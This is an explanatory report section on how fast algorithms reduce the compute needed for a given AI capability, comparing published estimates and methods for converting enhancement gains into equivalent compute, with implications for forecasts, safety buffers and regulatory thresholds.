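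A commenter argued that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both thought to have used compute inefficiently. When the author removed both models, the weighted mean was 44x and the median was still 16x. The commenter then withdrew the objection but still considered the method unreliable because its results vary so widely.

Errors in the compute data also push the estimate upwards. The method picks the model with the lowest compute at each stage, so it tends to pick models with underestimated compute. A few wrong entries led early versions of the analysis to give rates such as 200x. The author's overall estimate, which also takes other research into account, is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

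### Why the estimates differ

The difference between 6x and 60x comes partly from which models the researchers follow over time. Ho and colleagues mainly follow the most capable models, which are often not the most efficient. When they instead followed the models with the best methods, their estimate rose from 6x to 9x. They also tried a version of MIRI's method, which gave a median of 10x and a range of 2x to 400x. This median is fairly close to MIRI's 16x, so much of the remaining gap to 60x comes from how MIRI averages the slopes.

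Distillation could help followers catch up faster, because they can learn from models that already exist. MIRI counts distilled models for this reason. But adding distilled models hardly changed Ho and colleagues' main estimate, so leaving them out probably doesn't explain the gap.

The choice of benchmark matters more. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by roughly 2.5x to 3.5x a year for text prediction, MMLU and GPQA, but by more than 10x for mathematics and programming. The 2024 paper measured text prediction. MIRI's index gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks that require tools. Two years earlier, few developers trained models for such tasks, which is partly why older models do badly on the index.

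Ho and colleagues tested for a related problem by comparing models' scores on benchmarks that AI companies report with their scores on benchmarks the companies don't report. Models scored 0.12 capability points higher on the reported ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With k = 0.168, this small difference is equivalent to roughly doubling compute, since exp(0.12/0.168) ≈ 2.

MIRI's index also uses each reasoning model's score at its highest reasoning effort without counting the extra compute per question. As a check on the trend, the MIRI post compares Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model came out about 7.5 months later and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given score would fall about 40x a year. But the newer model reasons before answering, and it costs more to run on the benchmarks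 despite being smaller. Some of the compute saved in training is therefore used when the model answers questions.

Differences between companies can produce absurd estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues warn that a careless calculation would compound this fivefold difference over twelve months into an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, per year. Statistical models that assume methods depend only on the date have a subtler version of the same problem. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one published estimate.

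### Later estimates

Newer work hasn't narrowed the range much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Epoch AI lists the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress as 3x a year. Epoch AI's own best guess, which counts all training compute, is 10x a year.

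Tadepalli combined four estimates and got 2.5x. This figure mainly concerns the compute needed to run models, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute | Published range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper by Ho and others | 3x | 1.5–64x | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1–50x | The most capable models, without distilled ones |
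| Whitfill and colleagues | 3x | 2–40x | Mostly pretraining |
| MIRI | 20x | 2–200x | Catch-up, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2–50x | All training, including post-training |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | 1.5–7.5x | Mainly the compute to run a model |

The ranges overlap, but some are 95% intervals and others are one person's 80% intervals. The estimates also share much of their data and many of their weaknesses, so their agreement that progress is fast is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent studies would be.

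Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt the higher rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Their architectures don't look different enough to explain that. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain part of it, but Epoch AI isn't sure they add up to a million. In the Patel experiment, which varied data and recipes at small scale, the gain was only 1.57x a year.

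### From a yearly rate to a date

Forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic progress to get "effective compute", the compute needed to reach the same performance with older methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies 1.5x a year for better hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms to get 11.25x, which it rounds down to 10x. It also cites the estimate of 6x for algorithms, which would double the product to 22.5x.

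The choice can move a forecast by years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that used effective compute to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive. Cotra's median forecast was 2050. Epoch AI cites an argument that underestimating algorithmic progress may have made this forecast more than a decade too late.

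Suppose a capability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. The table shows how long it would take to reach that level if training compute stops growing, and if it grows 5x a year, the recent rate for the largest models according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years if compute grows 5x a year | Years if compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|
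| 1.57x | 4.5 | 20 |
| 3x | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 6x | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 20x | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 60x | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The uncertainty about algorithms matters much less while compute is growing quickly. Ho and colleagues, for example, extend the trend of 0.55 capability points a year to forecast a score of about 4.4 by October 2028, an increase of 1.65 points in three years. They don't need to split the trend into compute and methods for this forecast, as long as both continue as before. If compute stopped growing, only the contribution from methods would remain, which they estimate at about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The same increase would then take between 3 and 17 years.

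Even that assumes methods would improve at the same rate without more compute. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows too. Suppose compute growth falls from 5x to 2.2x a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. The 10,000-fold increase then takes 4.8 years if algorithmic progress stays at 3x a year, and 6.8 years if it slows in proportion.

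An error in a single compute-equivalent gain shifts a forecast by a fixed amount of time. If effective compute grows by a factor of G a year, an error of a factor of x moves the date by log(x)/log(G) years. With growth of 5x a year from compute alone, a 3x error moves the date by 8 months and a 10x error by 17 months. If algorithmic progress contributes a further factor of 3 a year, the shifts fall to 5 and 10 months. An error in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress is worse because it compounds. If a forecast uses 6x a year when the true rate is 3x, its estimate of effective compute is twice the correct value after one year and eight times the correct value after three.

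Some forecasts depend on whether the rate of algorithmic progress exceeds a threshold. Tadepalli models a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more compute or more human researchers. One condition is that efficiency grows faster than research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5x a year and research effort about 2.4x, so an error of less than 10% in either estimate could change whether this condition is met. Another condition concerns how quickly AI can take over new research tasks.

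Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. They held in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns that these shares aren't probabilities of a real explosion, but they show how much such a forecast depends on the rate of efficiency progress.

### Forecasting future post-training gains

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* also uses the estimates for Toolformer, Orca and LATS directly, to forecast how much more capable an existing model will become as people invent new enhancements for it. Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote it for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. The question matters for a model whose weights are public or stolen, because its developer can no longer stop others from improving it.

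They took most of their compute-equivalent gains from Davidson and colleagues, then adjusted them by judgement to represent an "average task". They assigned Toolformer a gain of about 7, a compromise between gains above 20 on some benchmarks and none on translation. They assigned LATS about 20 and Orca about 10.

Enhancements often overlap, so multiplying all the gains would overstate their combined effect. Lifland and colleagues shrank each new gain by raising it to a power that reflects how well it combines with earlier ones. Toolformer's gain of 7 got an exponent of 0.3, so it raised their total for tools from 9 to 9 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16. Orca got an exponent of 0, and so added nothing, because it needs a better model as a teacher.

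They then ranked five categories by total gain, from C₀ (the largest) to C₄, and combined them as

C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.22 × C₄^0.13.

Each exponent is 0.6 times the previous one. By October 2023, the totals in the table were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among several solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding (programs such as LATS that direct a model's work) and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a gain of about 45,000. Over the period studied, the trend was about a tenfold increase a year.

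The published errors in the cross-family estimates have little effect on this total. If Toolformer's true gain were 1 instead of 7, the combined gain would fall by only 7%, because tools are the smallest category. Reducing LATS from 20 to 2 would lower it by about 25%. But an error shared by every category grows when the categories are combined. If all five totals were three times too high, the combined gain would be about 13 times too high.

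The exponent of 0.6 matters far more. The combined gain falls to about 3,200 if the exponent is 0.4 and rises to 2.4 million if it is 0.8. Lifland and colleagues call the value arbitrary, describe the work as incomplete, and conclude that better forecasts need experiments on how enhancements combine. Their trend also differs greatly from Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year. If a public model needs the equivalent of 1,000 times more compute to become dangerous, it reaches that level in three years at 10x a year and in more than six at 3x.

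### Safety margins in equivalent compute

Davidson and colleagues propose that safety policies include a "safety buffer", which would restrict a model before future enhancements are likely to make it dangerous. If a company expresses that buffer in equivalent compute, any error in the estimated gains from enhancements will also be an error in the buffer.

Suppose a company expects danger at 100 times a model's present effective compute and allows a factor of 10 for future enhancements, so it believes a margin of 10 remains. If the true gain is 2.5, as it could be for Orca, the margin is 40 and the restrictions may be stricter than necessary. If it is 25, as it could be for LATS, the margin is only 4. A gain measured on general benchmarks may also poorly predict the gain in a dangerous skill. Lifland and colleagues therefore recommend testing enhancements directly on benchmarks related to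 dangerous capabilities.

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress affects how often developers need to run safety tests. Suppose a developer tests its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If compute grows 5x a year and the developer assumes algorithmic progress of 3x a year, it will schedule a test about every six months. If algorithmic progress is really 20x a year, effective compute will grow more than tenfold between tests.

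Legal thresholds have a similar problem because they are based on actual training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must lower such thresholds if developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, and cites rates of 3x to 60x a year for the fall in compute needed. To keep pace for two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁴ at the lower rate and 3 × 10²¹ at the higher one. The catch-up rate matters more here than progress among the most capable models, because the concern is how soon others can reproduce an existing capability.

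Lowering the threshold too far would cover many harmless models. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise thresholds over time, for example if models that were once a concern turn out to pose little risk. They recommend using compute only as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination, and then using tests of those models' capabilities to decide what precautions to require.

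## How can a comparison be designed or corrected?

A controlled experiment is the most reliable remedy. Davidson and colleagues recommend using one model family for the enhanced and unenhanced models, training compute-optimally, and choosing the benchmarks in advance. If outsiders can't retrain the models, as with ChatGPT, they must rely on statistical corrections, which remove less of the error.

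### Switching the enhancement on and off

For a controlled estimate, researchers score one base model with and without the enhancement. They then convert the difference in scores into compute, using a curve that relates score to compute for unenhanced models of the same family.

One of the cleaner estimates by Davidson and colleagues concerns retrieval, which lets a model look up similar passages in a large text database as it predicts the next words. The developers added retrieval to models that had all been trained on 420 billion tokens, so the ratio of parameters equals the ratio of compute. On C4, a collection of web text, a 425-million-parameter model with retrieval beat a 7.5-billion-parameter model without it, a compute gain of about 17 times. The gain was about 43 times on Wikitext103 and almost nothing on two other datasets. Differences between model families can't explain any of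 these results, but the gain depends heavily on the test.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, ran a paired test of distillation. Their teacher model has a reasoning mode that users can turn off. They had it answer the same prompts with the mode on and with it off, then trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. The general-purpose training set had 1.3 million examples. The table shows average scores, in percent, on two groups of benchmarks:

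| Parameters | Open-ended maths, plain answers | Open-ended maths, with reasoning | General multiple choice, plain answers | General multiple choice, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

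The plain-answer columns can serve as baseline curves, assuming that all five base models had the same amount of pretraining text. Straight-line interpolation on a logarithmic scale then gives a gain on open-ended maths of about 2.2 for the smallest model and 3.8 for the next. The 3-billion-parameter model with reasoning beats the plain 14-billion-parameter model, so its gain is above 4.7. On multiple choice, the smallest model does worse with reasoning, and the 3-billion-parameter model has a gain of only about 1.5. (The paper doesn't report these gains.)

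Boizard and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion because they count the compute used in fine-tuning. Answers with reasoning are 5 to 20 times as long as plain ones, so training on them takes more compute. On open-ended maths, the plain 7-billion-parameter model scores about as well as the 1.5-billion-parameter model with reasoning, which took 1.6 times as much compute to train. That figure must leave out pretraining, which takes far more compute for the larger model. Fine-tuning a larger model on plain answers was usually the better use of compute, except on open-ended tasks with models of at least 7 billion parameters. That conclusion suits someone who can download a pretrained model of any size, but it may not hold for a developer who has to pretrain the larger model.

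Even this design doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models that learned from reasoning also trained on many more tokens, and the teacher probably answered more questions correctly with its reasoning mode on.

### Suites of models for controlled comparisons

Training a family of models for one test is expensive, so some researchers release suites that others can reuse. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch for *EvoLM*, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters. They varied one stage at a time: pretraining, continued pretraining on mathematical text, fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning.

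Qi and colleagues wanted to avoid two problems with existing models. Published base models often differ in size, amount of data and data mixture at once. Researchers also sometimes use checkpoints, copies saved partway through a training run, in place of models trained with less compute. Checkpoints can perform worse than models from completed runs of the same length, because developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. A baseline curve through the checkpoints and the finished model is then too steep.

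The EvoLM results show how large the first problem can be. On English language tasks, the 4-billion-parameter EvoLM model trained on 320 billion tokens performs about as well as Qwen1.5-4B, which was trained on 3 trillion. If a researcher added a useless enhancement to the EvoLM model and compared it with Qwen1.5-4B, the enhancement would appear to reduce the training tokens needed by a factor of about 9.

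EvoLM's published scores also allow a rough estimate of the gain from reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that four models solved with and without it:

| Parameters and pretraining tokens | Relative pretraining compute | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 80 billion tokens | 1 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| 1 billion, 320 billion tokens | 4 | 14.1 | 20.1 |
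| 4 billion, 80 billion tokens | 4 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| 4 billion, 160 billion tokens | 8 | 22.0 | 27.8 |

With reinforcement learning, the first model beats both models that had four times its compute and only fine-tuning, but not the one that had eight times, so the gain is equivalent to between 4 and 8 times the compute. All four models also had 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining, and counting the compute for this lowers the upper limit to about 6.5. The estimate doesn't include the compute used for reinforcement learning itself.

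The baseline depends on how compute is split between parameters and tokens. Of the two models with equal compute, the 4-billion-parameter model had the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, yet it did worse than the 1-billion-parameter model, which had 320. A baseline curve through one model would give a different gain from a curve through the other.

How much reinforcement learning helps also depends on the earlier training stages. When Qi and colleagues skipped continued pretraining on mathematics, reinforcement learning sometimes left the model worse than fine-tuning alone did, and it helped more as they added more mathematical text. A paired test is therefore valid only for the kind of base model it used.

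### A ranking that reverses with model size

Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared post-training methods on Qwen2.5 models using a shared software framework called oxRL. The models, data and optimiser settings stayed the same as far as possible, and only the loss function changed, meaning the quantity that training tries to reduce. These are some of the GSM8K scores, in percent:

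| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

Of the three methods, supervised fine-tuning is the best at 1.5 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion, while SimPO goes from worst to best. Anyone who used each method's gain on the smaller model to predict the ranking on the larger one would get the order backwards.

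Li attributes the reversal to model size. The main alternative explanation is that Li produced the 7-billion-parameter results with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar scores at 3 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, because nobody tested full fine-tuning at 7 billion and the scores at 3 billion mostly reflect answer formatting. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the marking program required a specific answer format and 62.9% when the program was more flexible.

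The formatting problem would also ruin a compute-equivalent estimate. With strict marking, the unenhanced 3-billion-parameter model scores lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so the baseline curve falls as compute rises. Supervised fine-tuning brings the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 34.0%, which is higher than the 3-billion-parameter model's score and suggests a compute-equivalent gain above 6. Using one model family and identical code doesn't solve this if the benchmark mainly measures formatting. The differences between methods are also specific to GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods differ by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on the harder MATH benchmark.

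### Pairing reasoning models with their base models

For commercial models, the closest thing to a paired test is to compare a reasoning model with the base model its developer probably started from. Epoch AI did this in its August 2025 estimate for o1, and the same analysis pairs GPT-4o with o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the gains were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

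The pairs are partly guesses. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may contain improvements other than reasoning training. Epoch AI could not make estimates for most other companies. It had too few data points to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini.

Comparing a base model with its enhanced version can be misleading even when the developer publishes the base model. DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, but V3 had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier reasoning model. V3 therefore already had some of the enhancement, so comparing it with R1 understates the gain.

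Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides one true paired test, because users can turn its extended thinking on and off without changing the weights. Epoch AI used this to divide the gain between training and extended thinking, and found that they contributed about equally. Extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, and larger token budgets tended to give larger gains, so the split depends on how much thinking the model does.

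### Why one family is not enough

The estimates for chain-of-thought prompting show how much a result can depend on the model family, even when both models in a comparison belong to it. Google trained its PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens each. On two sets of mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model's results more than switching to the largest model did, which gives a gain of about 9. On a task of joining letters from several words, the gain was above 67. Improvements were smaller on other benchmarks.

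For their second estimate, Davidson and colleagues used models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, which they expected to be less undertrained. They drew a line through the two models' scores without the prompting, then found the model size at which the line reached the smaller model's score with the prompting.

| Dataset | Gain from chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7 |
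| ARC, challenge set | 1.5 |
| ARC, easy set | 1.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.4 |
| LogiQA | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 1.2 |
| Aqua (algebra problems) | 0.05 |

The Aqua figure is meaningless because the larger model scored lower than the smaller one without chain-of-thought prompting. The prompting raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. The calculation also assumes that both models were trained on the same number of tokens.

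The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much PaLM's undertraining matters. By that formula, an optimally trained model would match the loss of the largest PaLM with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, instead of the 2.5 × 10²⁴ that Google used. It would match the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 2.9 × 10²³. Going from the 62-billion-parameter model to the largest is therefore equivalent to only about tripling the compute of an optimally trained model, which lowers the gain from 9 to about 3. The less mathematical tasks may account for the rest of the gap.

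The full set of fitted-curve estimates for Minerva, the version of PaLM with extra scientific training, shows what happens when a curve from one family has to stretch too far:

| Benchmark | Extra training | Extra training and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics questions | 5 | 12 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |

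On MATH, majority voting multiplies the gain by about 700, compared with 1.2 on GSM8K. The gain is 10^(Δ/s), where Δ is the improvement in points and s is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, so when s is small, a modest error in it changes the gain a lot. If PaLM's true slope on MATH were 25% steeper, the gain would fall from 1,700 to about 380 without majority voting, and from 1,200,000 to about 73,000 with it. The same change in slope on GSM8K would reduce the gain only from 5 to 3.6.

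Undertraining probably makes the fitted slope too shallow, because the largest PaLM scores lower than a well-trained model with its compute would. Correcting for undertraining with the same loss formula also lowers the more cautious bound for MATH from 67 to about 19. This is still a large gain, but there is no good reason to believe the figures in the thousands or millions.

### Adding a term for each family

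When researchers can't retrain the models, they can try to estimate each family's efficiency from published scores. Ruan took the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and looked for weighted combinations of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. One combination captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%.

Ruan's separate line for each model family is hard to estimate because most families have only three to five models. With only three models, little data is left to test the fit, and a straight line often fits three rising points well by chance.

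Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced the number of unknowns by giving all families the same slopes. In their model, a language model's level of a skill such as reasoning is

skill = α_i + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N × log D),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and α_i is the efficiency of family i. Only α_i changes from one family to another, so one model is enough to place a new family. Separate terms for N and D also let the formula account for undertraining, which a curve based on compute alone can't do.

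The family term connects directly to the distortion formula. Suppose for simplicity that skill = α_i + β log C, so only total compute C matters. The ratio of the two families' efficiency factors is then

e_S/e_L = exp((α_S − α_L)/β),

where S and L are again the small enhanced model and the large one. If α_S exceeds α_L by 0.7 and β is 0.5, S's family is about four times as efficient, and a reported gain of 20 falls to about 5.

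The correction works only if α_S comes from unenhanced models. Maia Polo and colleagues intend this term to absorb everything specific to a model family, including data quality and post-training. If the researcher estimated it from the enhanced model, it would absorb the enhancement too, and the corrected gain would be about 1.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks by predicting the scores of larger models in families for which it had little data. Its average errors were similar to or lower than those of a method based on model size and tokens. This supports using shared slopes to predict scores, but a small error in a score can still lead to a large error in estimated compute.

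The shared slopes are also the main weakness. The three LLaMA families that Ho and colleagues studied had noticeably different slopes, which a single α_i cannot describe. A family term for a broad skill also does not capture an advantage on one benchmark, such as GPT-J's lead over GPT-3 on questions in other languages.

### Comparing models at equal loss

Measuring performance by loss avoids some problems with benchmarks, such as the effect of answer formats. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares the compute that a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters needed to reach the same loss on OpenWebText when trained with and without a given algorithm.

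Comparing loss per token requires both models to use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 500 on the same passage. One splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, so their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. On the curve of Kaplan and colleagues, that 25% difference would correspond to a factor of about 87 in compute, even though the models predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead solves this problem.

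Differences in training data are harder to correct. A model trained on many scientific papers will predict another paper better than an equally capable model trained on news, and the reverse will hold for a news article. Researchers can measure both models' loss on several kinds of text, but no single text gives a neutral comparison.

Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal ability. In EvoLM, continued pretraining on mathematics gradually lowered the model's accuracy on general language tasks, which test how well it predicts text. The same training raised its score on a corrected version of GSM8K from 6.0% to as much as 21.0%. A comparison based on general text could therefore rank the models in the wrong order for mathematics. This method also can't measure the gain from enhancements such as a calculator or a new prompt, which help a model solve problems without changing how well it predicts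 ordinary text.

### Comparing with the best models at the same compute

Another approach is to replace the single large model with a curve based on thousands of models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected about 5,000 existing test results and evaluated about 2,400 more open models. For each benchmark, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that only about 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute:

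q(C) = y₀ + H × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C).

Here y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, H is its height, a and b set its position and steepness, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the boundary is 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 56% on MMLU Pro.

Zhang and colleagues designed the boundary for planning training budgets, but it could also serve as a baseline. A researcher would find the compute at which q(C) equals the enhanced model's score, then divide it by the enhanced model's compute. The resulting ratio doesn't depend on whether one large model, such as OPT-66B, was unusually inefficient. It is also a stricter measure than the usual definition, because the models near the boundary already have other enhancements. A ratio above 1 means the enhanced model beats nearly all post-trained models with the same compute.

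Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is weak evidence that the boundaries are accurate, because a boundary too high for any model to reach would have 100% of models below it and would also be off by only 2 points. On a more informative measure, which penalises boundaries that are too high as well as too low, the curve's average error on later models was about 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignores compute.

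The boundaries for mathematics changed over time. In a related fit based on parameter counts, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. If a researcher compared a typical good model from the end of that period with a boundary from the start, the model would appear to have an enormous gain. The attainable score on MMLU Pro also rose, from 15% to 52%, although some of that rise may come from longer training, which parameter counts don't measure.

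Converting a score into compute is least reliable where the curve is flat. For example, on a boundary that levels off at 90% (y₀ = 0.1, H = 0.8, b = 1.5), raising the score from 60% to 62% takes about 1.18 times as much compute, while raising it from 85% to 87% takes about 2.3 times as much.

The boundary does not correct for several confounders. It counts only the base model's pretraining compute, so the effects of heavy reinforcement learning or distillation can be mistaken for efficiency. Models trained on similar test tasks can raise the boundary, and an efficient new family with few models in the data might fall above it even without the enhancement.

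Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect leaked test questions without access to the models' weights. They used scores on MATH-500 to predict scores on AIME 2025, then checked whether models released after that competition did better than predicted. The difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15, with 90 models). This check could miss practice that raises both scores.

### What to report with a cross-family estimate

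Sometimes a comparison between families is the only one available. A reader can judge the result much better if the researcher reports the following:

- **Compute for both models, with the uncertainty in each figure.** The report should say whether the totals include fine-tuning, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.
- **Scores without the enhancement.** These show whether the small model was already ahead. All scores should come from the same prompts and marking rules.
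- **Known differences in architecture and data.** These include tokens per parameter, release dates, and any training on similar tasks.
- **The likely direction of each error.** An undertrained large model makes the gain look too high, for example, while fine-tuning of the large model makes it look too low.
- **A range for the gain**, or a statement that the comparison gives only a lower bound.

Models' scores before an enhancement matter when comparing their gains from it, even if nobody converts those gains into compute. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the benefit of taking eight answers instead of one for four models with reasoning and four without. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points with reasoning and 3.5 points without it, but the models with reasoning started at about 95% and had less room to improve. Both groups gained about a quarter of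 the points still available to them. An earlier version of the paper mistakenly compared the raw gains.

A researcher can calculate a range for the gain by combining independent errors on a logarithmic scale. If the compute ratio is 10, and both it and the efficiency ratio could be off by a factor of 3 either way, the combined factor is 3^√2 ≈ 4.7, so the gain is between about 2 and 47. This doesn't work for Orca, because a higher guess for ChatGPT's compute also implies a smaller correction for efficiency. In such cases, it is better to calculate the gain separately for each plausible scenario.
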